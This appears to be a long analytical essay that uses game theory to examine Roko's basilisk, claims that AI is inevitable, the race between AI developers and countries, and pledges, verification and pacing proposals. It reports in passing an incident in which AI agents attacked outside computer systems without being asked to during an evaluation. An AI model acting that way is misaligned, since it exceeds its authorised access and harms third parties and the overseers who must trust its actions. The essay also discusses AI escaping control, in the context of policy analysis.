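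In his book *How We Cooperate* (2019), the economist John Roemer sets out a method of optimisation that he based on the Kantian test. In one version of his *Kantian equilibrium*, nobody would want everyone to increase or reduce their efforts by the same proportion.

Suppose the engineers can choose how many hours to work, and the machine will punish each in proportion to the hours she held back. They are all working full time, and each has an expected loss of 605. If one of them alone cuts her hours by a tenth, her expected loss rises to 606.9. If they all do, it falls to 547.2. Someone looking for an ordinary equilibrium would therefore keep working full time. Roemer's engineer would want everyone to make the cut, then another, and so on until nobody was helping. Roemer's method describes cooperation between people who trust each other to reason this way, so an engineer who makes the first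 cut without that trust has the higher expected loss of 606.9.

### Agreeing to build a machine that punishes

All these calculations assume that the engineers know the machine will punish refusers. In early 2026, an answer on LessWrong to a user worried about Roko's basilisk questioned this assumption. It treated the usual fear as a prisoner's dilemma among human builders, in which each worries that somebody else will build a machine that punishes those who didn't contribute. But the builders must first agree that any such machine will be of the punishing kind, or the race to avoid punishment never begins. Reaching that agreement is a difficult coordination problem, made harder because the builders would be deliberately aiming at something strange and menacing.

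The engineers' numbers show how much agreement they would need. If ten designs were equally likely and only one punished anybody, the treatment gap would average 5. That is far below the gap of about 18.5 that an engineer needs even when everyone else is helping.

The worried user objected that builders would not need to agree on anything, because they could predict that a future AI would want people to have hastened its creation. The reply rightly pointed out that wanting to exist does not imply extortion. Another point in the reply was that people may already be unintentionally coordinating on something worse, a machine likely to kill everyone. Such a machine would not spare even its builders, so it should be easier to stop if the danger were obvious to everyone.

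### When a few builders are enough

Five founders could write the punishment into the design before hiring anyone, so not every builder has to agree to it. The founders have a motive to do this, because the threat may bring them recruits. The need for agreement therefore protects people well when many independent projects have different aims, but offers little protection from a dominant project whose founders have already chosen their terms.

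A few builders might also be able to finish the machine by themselves. Suppose the five founders can give it a 60 percent chance of existing, and nobody else's help adds anything. Each of the other 95 engineers then loses 605 if she helps and 630 if she refuses, whatever the rest do. None of the three objections works against these 95:

- The machine really is coming whatever they do as a group.
- If they all follow the inevitability argument, each is 25 better off.
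- Evidence that similar colleagues are refusing is no comfort, because those refusals do nothing to stop the machine.

The inevitability argument is strongest here, at least as advice about self-interest. But founders who could manage alone would have little reason to threaten anybody. If they threaten 95 people to recruit them, they probably think those people's help matters, or at least that their opposition would.

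In the case of the 37 enthusiasts, by contrast, the reluctant engineers' help does add to the risk. The 63 reluctant engineers are in a prisoner's dilemma, so self-interest is collectively self-defeating even by Parfit's stricter definition. The objection from correlation is also strong. If the other 62 would otherwise refuse, an engineer gains only 0.1 by joining the enthusiasts, so refusing is better if even one colleague's choice matches hers.

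### When everybody is already helping

"Everybody helps" is an equilibrium, so the inevitability argument can be sound advice for a selfish person when everyone else is helping. The hundred engineers could have stopped the machine, and they have all made themselves worse off, but neither fact makes refusing any better for one of them. The need to agree on a punishing machine gives her no reason to refuse either, because the engineers are already building one. She may still doubt that it will work as designed.

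A group can end up in such a position because one option stands out. In another of Budolfson's cases, everyone on Earth must separately choose a number, and each person sees a neon sign reading "One Million". If they all choose the same number, each person gains a millionth of that number in dollars. If they don't, everyone becomes much poorer. Each person should choose one million and gain a dollar, although each would have gained a billion dollars if everyone had chosen a quadrillion. A prominent announcement that the machine is inevitable could work like the sign. It may be reasonable for each engineer to act on the announcement, but that doesn't show that the machine was inevitable.

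The objection from correlation still holds even here for someone who accepts evidential reasoning. If an engineer's choice matches those of three colleagues, only 96 people help when she refuses, and she loses 604.8, slightly less than the 605 she would lose by helping. If her choice matches those of ten colleagues, she loses 560.7 by refusing.

A causal theorist can reduce losses by the same amount through an agreement. If four engineers could bind themselves to refuse together, each would lose 604.8. They would need a way to enforce the agreement, because any of them could cut her loss to 587 by going back to work while the other three stayed away. A larger group could keep such an agreement more easily. Once 64 of the engineers had stopped, only 36 would still be helping, and none of the 64 would have a selfish reason to return.

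## Test the argument as AI developers use it

People who build AI that they call dangerous often say it is coming anyway, but they rarely say it would punish them for refusing to help. Most say they hope to make it less dangerous than a rival would, so the treatment gap, g, barely matters to their argument. That argument depends on how much they speed up AI, how likely they are to build it first, and how much safer their version would be.

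### What developers have said

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public largely through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In another email, listed in The Tech Emails Files, Altman told Musk that the mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals.

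Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company builds AI. Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers need access to the most advanced AI. It acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

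In *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document that Anthropic uses to train its AI, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position peculiar because it is building what it thinks may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They describe this as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They add that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. Unlike the weapons scientists in Glover's essay, they do not offer this as an excuse, and write that the company takes full responsibility for its actions.

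Anthropic's chief executive has stated the aim in a testable form. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by building carefully, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. He also opposes stopping because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on a rival. If every rival gave up, he would still have the other two, though he could go more slowly.

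OpenAI's leaders also give reasons that do not depend on a rival. In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and mentioned its value for science, medicine and new businesses. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In 2015 Altman had thought that humanity almost certainly did not have the choice of never building it.

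### A test for the careful builder

To see what Amodei's claim about overall risk requires, suppose the feared AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving if a careful firm stays out of the industry and a 70 percent chance if it enters. If the firm enters and the AI arrives, there is a 30 percent chance that the firm built it first. A rival's version would do harm H = 1,000, as before, and the firm's version would do harm h.

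- If the firm stays out, the expected harm is 0.6 × 1,000 = 600.
- If it enters, the expected harm is 0.7 × (0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × h), which is 490 + 0.21h.

Entry reduces the expected harm only if h is below about 524, so the firm's AI must be little more than half as harmful as a rival's. If s is the firm's chance of being first, the general condition is:

**h/H < 1 − (p₁ − p₀)/(s × p₁)**

The table gives the greatest harm that the firm's own version can do if entry is to reduce the expected harm.

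| Firm's chance of being first | Entry raises the chance of AI to 0.65 | To 0.7 | To 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 231 | Entry always adds harm | Entry always adds harm |
| 30% | 744 | 524 | 167 |
| 50% | 846 | 714 | 500 |

In the middle column, a firm with less than about a 14 percent chance of being first would increase the expected harm even if its own AI were harmless. It can improve its chance by working faster, but this may also make the AI more likely to arrive. If working faster raises a firm's chance of being first from 30 to 50 percent and the chance that the AI arrives from 0.7 to 0.8, the firm's limit falls from 524 to 500.

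The firm may also influence what its rivals build. If its example makes their versions 10 percent less harmful, its limit rises from 524 to about 757. If the extra competition makes them cut corners and their versions become 10 percent more harmful, the limit falls to about 290. The limit also depends on what the founders would otherwise have done. If they would have campaigned for regulation and lowered the chance of AI from 0.6 to 0.57, the limit is about 381.

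A firm that expects its AI to do more good than harm has a negative h. If it expects to do as much good as a rival would do harm, it passes the test in this example no matter how much it speeds up AI. Its case then depends mostly on confidence in its own product, and it hardly needs to claim that AI is inevitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong about that, he still needs to argue that AI is inevitable.

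### Whether AI was coming regardless

Altman's email was about whether humanity could stop AI development. A firm deciding whether to enter the field needs a narrower estimate, the chance that the AI arrives without that firm.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) gives the main reason for thinking this chance is high. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power. He also expects that authoritarian countries would continue if companies in democracies stopped.

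Yet he and his colleagues helped to develop the recipe. Several of Anthropic's founders led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI and worked out the scaling laws, which showed that AI improves predictably as developers train larger models on more data. Somebody else would probably have found the same pattern before long. But in 2023, when Anthropic cited rapid progress as a reason to expect more, its founders' own results were part of that progress.

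Amodei's essay also calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", while describing humanity's passage to powerful AI as "inevitable". These claims are consistent, because powerful AI could arrive without causing a disaster. But the belief that it will arrive can be self-fulfilling too. Investors who think its arrival is certain put money into it, and engineers who think so may see no point in refusing to work on it.

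The political scientist Dave Karpf rejects the premise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because people develop the technologies that make money, and regulation affects which ones do. Katja Grace has pointed to valuable technologies that people have held back, such as human cloning. These examples show that restraint is possible, but cloning was never expected to be as profitable as AI. Amodei estimates AI's profits at trillions of dollars a year and calls this "the trap", because so great a prize makes it hard for a civilisation to impose any restraint.

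The expense of AI also counts against the idea that it almost emerges by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls building AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. A project on that scale needs investors, power stations and advanced chips, and governments can restrict all of them. Amodei himself thinks democracies could slow autocracies down for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment.

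Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, and used it well. It is plausible that somebody would eventually have built powerful AI without OpenAI or Anthropic, but much less plausible that they would have built it just as soon. A firm that brings the date forward uses up some of the time that Amodei now wants to gain.

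### Whether new firms sped up the others

Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without a particular company, so any estimate of the difference between p₀ and p₁ is a guess. Developers' statements and actions give some idea of its direction. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, has surely made many mistakes and has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead.

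The company's clearest early example of restraint was holding back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. It began releasing Claude only once the gap between its model and the best publicly available ones had narrowed, which suggests it expected an earlier release to intensify the race. Rivals soon released comparable systems, however, so one firm's restraint may achieve little.

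A firm that stays slightly behind its rivals probably speeds them up less than one that leads. By September 2026, however, Karpf was writing that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei says that the company's good influence on others also works better when it leads, so the strategy gives it a reason to seek the lead, where it does most to speed up the field.

The companies' histories suggest how one company's entry into AI development can lead to another's. Altman proposed what became OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google, and people who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI. In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to coordinate, according to a report by The Information relayed in Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). Anthropic was one of the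 competitors he had in mind.

Each firm's founders may think their entry is justified even if the entries together do no good. Suppose one careful firm has entered, and its AI would do harm of 500. The expected harm falls from 600 to 595, and the first AI to arrive would now do harm of 850 on average. A second, equally careful firm then raises the chance of AI from 0.7 to 0.8 and has a 30 percent chance of being first. The expected harm becomes 0.8 × (0.7 × 850 + 0.3 × 500) = 596, slightly more than before the second firm entered. But if the second firm's founders think the first is no more careful than anyone else, they will calculate that their entry reduces the expected harm from 700 to 680.

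### Whether their safety work spread

A firm that makes its rivals safer could justify its entry even if it had little chance of being first. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and describes how hiring contributes to it. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

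He is well placed to see this happen, but he also has an interest in believing it. Outside evidence is harder to interpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach notes that the frameworks may have developed in parallel, and in an updated version he says that the resemblance does not prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top. All three companies faced similar problems and public pressure, so they might have written similar documents anyway.

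Events in 2026 also suggest that good practices had not spread far enough. During an evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei warned against treating this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents did little economic damage, so they are weak evidence of how the companies' systems would compare in a catastrophe. But they give no reason to assume a difference as large as the one in the invented example, where the careful firm's AI has to be about half as harmful as a rival's.

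Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need advanced AI has held up better. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when AI was too weak for sophisticated deception, and he calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. But researchers could have access to such models without starting a company that competes to build them. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees.

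Anthropic says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but it may not find out in time. In 2023 it warned that if the safety problem is unsolvable, the situation might look promising until very powerful AI exists. It also acknowledged that its work on AI might bias its view of how fast the technology would progress. The same bias could affect its estimate of h, and so could commercial pressure. According to Askell and Carlsmith, commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission, so the people who judge whether its AI is safe enough to justify the race also need that AI to sell.

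### The case for racing

Governments face a similar argument about rival countries rather than rival companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on AI safety were fanciful. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he reasoned that if the American and Chinese governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Each would be tempted to break the agreement by using AI to build better AI as fast as possible, and would fear that the other was about to do the same. He added that climate treaties, which he thought dramatically easier, had not gone well.

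Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that countries cannot escape the race to build AGI by relying on deterrence, as they do with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it can retaliate if another country attacks. But those who most fear AGI believe that building it and "firing" it are the same action. A country that kept its promise not to build AGI would therefore have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built one and managed to control it. Ash concluded that nobody could leave the race even if they wanted to.

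Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* accepts that deterrence will not work but draws the opposite conclusion, that countries need to change the terms of the contest. While the winner takes everything, building more chips and bigger models only brings disaster closer. Restraint also doesn't have to depend on the threat of retaliation. Papenhausen recalls the fear, before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. A government that believed this would have had reason enough not to test the bomb, even without a threat from an enemy. If both governments think their own AI is likely enough to escape control, each has the same reason for restraint.

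How unstable a treaty would be depends on how likely governments think disaster is. In the earlier example from Papenhausen's model, a country that saw a 20 percent chance of disaster could tolerate up to 56 percent distrust of its rival. If it sees a 12 percent chance, about 19 percent distrust is enough to break the treaty, and at 10 percent, any distrust is enough. Aschenbrenner's warning is therefore sound for governments that see a modest risk, but becomes weaker as their estimate of the risk rises.

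The heads of the main Western AI companies seem to be near the point where this matters. Amodei and Musk have each put the risk at 10 percent or more. Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that it is probably not negligible. Papenhausen concludes that, given their own views, these leaders should think cooperation with China is possible. That follows only if they also consider disaster more than about nine times as bad as winning is good.

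Aschenbrenner's comparison with climate treaties is weaker. A country is tempted to burn more coal whatever other countries do, because it keeps most of the gain while the whole world shares the damage. But a country that thinks its own AI would probably ruin it isn't tempted to build it while its rivals hold back.

People who want to race also disagree with their critics about how bad losing would be. A commenter on Papenhausen's post thought that a winner would be unlikely to wipe out the losers completely, and that most of a loser's values would survive if the winner shared them. This is more reassuring if the winner is Google than if it is an authoritarian government. Fear of China may be a reason for the United States to stay ahead, but it gives one American company little reason to race another. Amodei accepts much of this. He thinks a common legal framework could manage the race between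 companies in democracies, and chip controls could give those companies time to build more carefully while staying ahead of the autocracies.

### What talk of a race can do

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk makes it harder for rivals to discuss safety and can encourage a real race, in which developers have a reason to cut corners on safety. If somebody then wins, they may gain a dangerous amount of power.

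In the stag hunt, this talk raises distrust, x. An American official who reads that China would never stop has more reason to support a faster American programme. A Chinese official who reads the same claim learns that influential Americans expect a race and are preparing for one. Both may then become more willing to build, although neither has learned anything new about what the other wants.

Altman's comparison to the Manhattan Project has also been used as a warning. In 2026, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, likened the AI race to the project, and Axios reports that he warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one.

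A defender of racing can reply that a rival's ambitions may be real, and that people have to be able to warn about them. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to judge a warning only by its effects. But those who give the warning then need evidence about the rival. Amodei predicts that authoritarian countries would carry on, mainly because of AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement. These are reasons to expect that a country would be tempted to carry on, and they apply equally to the United States, where he thinks some restraint is possible.

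### What the two governments believe

There is little public evidence about American and Chinese beliefs. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, though Papenhausen admits that outsiders can hardly tell how to interpret this. A leader who fears losing control has a reason to hold back if others do, but a leader might also talk about the danger to slow rivals or to justify stricter control at home.

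The American government has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November 2026. A hotline is useful to two countries that expect accidents, whether they plan to slow down or race. Altman has urged the two countries to cooperate on safety rules even while they compete, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), but he does not speak for either government.

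Outside experts disagree about where the danger lies. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the period before AGI, when neither country can be sure how close the other is. The important facts for the stag hunt are how likely each government thinks its own AI is to escape control, and whether it would expect the other government to keep an agreement. Speeches about the dangers of AI provide some evidence about the first but almost none about the second, which is the one Aschenbrenner and Ash are most confident about.

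## Change what people expect of each other

An engineer who refuses while the other 99 help loses 18.7 more than if she joined them, and she lowers the machine's chance of existing by only 0.6 percentage points. She can achieve more by changing the conditions in which she and her colleagues choose, mainly their distrust of each other, the treatment gap and the effect of one person's help.

Distrust is usually the easiest of these to change. An engineer who expects at most 36 others to help does better by refusing, even if the machine and its threat stay the same.

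If the treatment gap falls below about 18.5, a person does better by refusing to help, even when everyone else helps. A credible promise of compensation worth 32 to each refuser would reduce the gap from 50 to 18. For example, a foreign government could offer visas and jobs to civil servants who stay out of a would-be dictator's party. Nobody can promise to compensate refusers after a machine has taken power, but outsiders could demand to inspect its design or press for a law against designing it to favour helpers.

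The effect of one person's help depends on whether someone would replace her. In the earlier example, refusing was better if the chance of a replacement was below 75 percent. She can lower that chance by persuading the people who might take her post to refuse too. A government can lower it for everyone by restricting something every replacement would need, such as advanced chips.

### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

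Suppose the engineers circulate a pledge to refuse that binds nobody until a set number have signed. The table shows a signer's position once the pledge takes effect, assuming everyone who hasn't signed helps create the agent.

| Signatures needed | Others who help | Signer's loss if she refuses | Signer's loss if she helps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 378 | 371 | Help |
| 63 | 37 | 233.1 | 233 | Help |
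| 64 | 36 | 226.8 | 227 | Refuse |
| 80 | 20 | 126 | 131 | Refuse |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 11 | Refuse |

Once 64 people have signed, at most 36 others can help, so each signer does best by refusing. The 36 who haven't signed can each expect at most 35 other helpers, so if they have the same payoffs as everyone else, they also do best by refusing. Nobody helps, and the project ends.

Until the 64th engineer signs, a signer is free to help, so she doesn't risk refusing alone. Requiring more signatures makes the pledge more robust once it takes effect but less likely to take effect at all. If each engineer independently had a 99 percent chance of signing, a pledge that needed all 100 would take effect about 37 percent of the time.

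Economists call a promise of this kind an *assurance contract*. Alexander Tabarrok's *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) explains it with the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works on the dike alone wastes effort worth 100. If the others build it, he gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. He may therefore stay at home either because he doubts that the others will come or because he expects them to come and can enjoy the dike without working.

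The mayor can deal with the first reason by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. She can deal with the second by requiring everybody to turn up, since then nobody gets a dike without working. But if even the walk to the town hall takes some effort, the town is now in a stag hunt. A resident who expects the others to stay at home will stay at home too, so pessimism can still be self-fulfilling.

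### Paying people if the pledge fails

The engineers have little trouble with free riding, because they lose nothing by refusing once enough others refuse. Pessimism is a bigger problem. Suppose signing the pledge lowers each engineer's payoff by 1, because her managers will see who signed. If she expects the pledge to fail, she won't sign.

Tabarrok's solution is for the organiser to pay the signers if the contract fails. Suppose that if fewer than 64 people sign, the contract fails, the organiser pays each signer the promised 2, and everybody helps build the machine. The table shows what an engineer gains by signing.

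| Other engineers who sign | Gain from signing, no payment | Gain from signing, with payment |
|---|---|---|
| 62 or fewer | −1 | 1 |
| Exactly 63 | 604 | 604 |
| 64 or more | −1 | −1 |

With the payment, an engineer who expects failure has a reason to sign, so failure is no longer an equilibrium. In every equilibrium where the engineers don't choose at random, exactly 64 sign and the organiser pays nothing. If by mistake only 63 signed, the organiser would owe 126. Tabarrok called his version a *dominant* assurance contract because, when it requires everybody's signature, signing is better whatever the others do.

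The idea has worked well in laboratory experiments. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten people two minutes to pledge money to projects that were worth more to the group than they cost. If a project missed its target, everyone got their money back. Without bonuses, projects that started slowly usually missed by a wide margin. A 20 percent bonus on money pledged in the first half, payable only if the project failed, raised the success rate by more than half. People kept pledging in the second half, when new pledges no longer earned a bonus. Cason and colleagues compare the bonus to deposit insurance, which also pays nothing when it works.

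An offer to pay may also persuade people that a project is sound. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that an organiser with a weak project is less likely to make the offer, because they are more likely to have to pay.

In practice, organisers have to pay about a third of the time, according to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, so they need money to back the promise. Simple refunds may also matter less than the theory suggests. *No Refund, No Problem* found that automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly, in an experiment where almost every group reached its target. The people in these experiments were giving money to something they wanted. They didn't have to turn down a salary or defy a threat, so the results are only a rough guide to what frightened engineers would do.

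### How pledges fail

Some signers may go on helping in secret. If 64 people sign and the other 36 all help, one secret helper brings the total to 37, and the honest signers would do slightly better by helping too. If the pledge needed 80 signatures, 16 signers could cheat before the rest had a selfish reason to join them, even if all 20 non-signers helped.

A pledge also fails if the people who matter most to the project don't sign it. If five founders can build the agent without anyone else, 95 signatures from the others won't stop the project, and each signer only makes herself worse off. Organisers should therefore consider what the signers contribute to the project as well as how many there are.

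The third danger is a signer who wants the feared agent. With 37 enthusiasts among the hundred engineers, only 63 are reluctant, so a pledge that needs 64 signatures needs at least one enthusiast to sign. He might sign to look harmless. He might also sign to encourage rivals to stand down while he carries on, which is why the most aggressive countries in Baliga and Sjöström's model call themselves doves.

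Finally, a list of people who have promised to refuse would help a vengeful dictator or machine find them. The organiser can keep names secret until enough people have signed, but then the signers have to trust the organiser's count.

### Verification and penalties

Suppose all hundred engineers have promised to refuse and intend to do so, but each thinks that every colleague has a 45 percent chance of helping in secret. Each expects about 45 helpers, so each decides to help. A trusted inspector could prevent this by publishing a daily count of the people working on the agent. The inspector needs no power to punish anyone, because engineers in a stag hunt need only assurance that enough others will refuse.

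Suppose the project pays each helper the bonus of 12, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. An engineer who knows from the inspector that nobody else is working still gains 1 by going to work. The agreement therefore needs a fine as well as an inspector to find the people who should pay it. If the inspector catches half of those who cheat, the fine must be above 2 to deter an engineer who expects nobody else to cheat. An engineer who expects 36 others to cheat gains 11.8 by joining them, so the fine must be above 23.6. Distrust therefore raises the fine needed to enforce an agreement, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

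The same applies to countries. In Papenhausen's model, a country that sees a 20 percent chance of disaster will stop building if inspections bring its distrust below 56 percent. A country that sees a 5 percent chance gains 5 by building even when it is certain that its rival has stopped. It will keep a treaty only if the expected penalty for cheating is larger than that gain. No court can impose such a penalty on the United States or China, so each would have to deter the other with sanctions or retaliation.

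### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signatures that day, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, which might be needed later.

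Nobody promised to stop anything, however many people signed, so the letter was not a conditional pledge. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz praised the wording for letting people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether the time to slow down had come. That probably brought in more signatures, but it also makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer would do.

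Mowshowitz quotes one count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that put the signers at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's and DeepMind's. The shares are small, but the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who can do more about the pace of AI than hundreds of their staff. About a quarter of the first day's signers were anonymous. Some may have feared for their jobs, though others had different reasons. One well-known OpenAI employee, for example, gave his real name, but the organisers preferred his pseudonym. An anonymous signature adds to the evidence of what people think, but nobody can hold the signer to it.

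The letter mainly changed what people expected of each other. A worried researcher at Google could now see that senior people at rival companies shared her worry, and they knew she could see it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the future of AI, became more optimistic about how humanity would handle it, largely because of the letter.

### From statements to rules

Expectations shifted again on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. At the end of the month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But a company that meant to keep racing could also have endorsed a slower pace. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that eleven weeks after the essay there were still no new laws and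 no real enforcement.

Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, since any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. That is also true of a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a company would slow down if it could see that the others had. Amodei wants a slower pace, which he thinks companies could coordinate on without losing their commercial advantage. But he opposes a complete halt, and not only because of rivals. If he means what he says, assurance that the others would do the same might persuade him to accept a slower pace, but not a halt.

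Amodei's September plan began with verification. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. He called this the key step for checking any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for the others. This access reassures rivals only if they can learn what the evaluators find.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed turning the promises into law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it".

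A law with penalties could work even if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. It would also remove the need for rivals to agree among themselves to slow down, which competition law may prevent. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

The idea of stopping together is older than these essays. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that AI developers pause when tests reveal dangerous abilities, and cited a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts thought companies should do so. The experts were saying what companies should do, which is much easier to agree on than what one's own company will do if its rivals carry on.

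### What Anthropic's delay could cause

Anthropic also took some steps by itself. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. No incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. That period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

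The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The table gives the group's median estimates.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research arrives 2 weeks later |
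| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

Six weeks shrink to a few days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even an effect several times larger would be a small fraction of the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) looked at a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone it by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their results don't independently confirm its estimates.

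The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down to 50. He later changed that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), and repeated that the driver needs to stop. The estimates support him on the direct effect of Anthropic's own measures.

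### What the delay could signal

The delay might matter more through its effect on rivals. If a rival is only just distrustful enough to build, seeing the delay could persuade it not to, which could achieve far more than the few days' delay itself. The delay would not sway a much more distrustful rival, or one that saw so little danger that it would build anyway. Even a causal decision theorist can count this influence in favour of restraint, because seeing the delay causes the rival to change its mind.

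A signal is convincing if a company that planned to keep racing would not have sent it. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the commercial cost, even though the delay does little to postpone the danger. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to dismiss as a mere gesture.

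Other facts weaken the signal. A company that cared only about winning might also stop to protect its model weights from thieves. Investors did not seem to find the measures expensive, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The 14 days are also far fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Rivals can reasonably conclude that Anthropic will accept a small disadvantage to show that restraint is possible, but they have not yet seen it accept a large one.

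The AI Futures Project proposes a much stronger signal. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then trying hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would sacrifice enough by pausing to make the signal believable, and the plan limits its losses if China doesn't respond.

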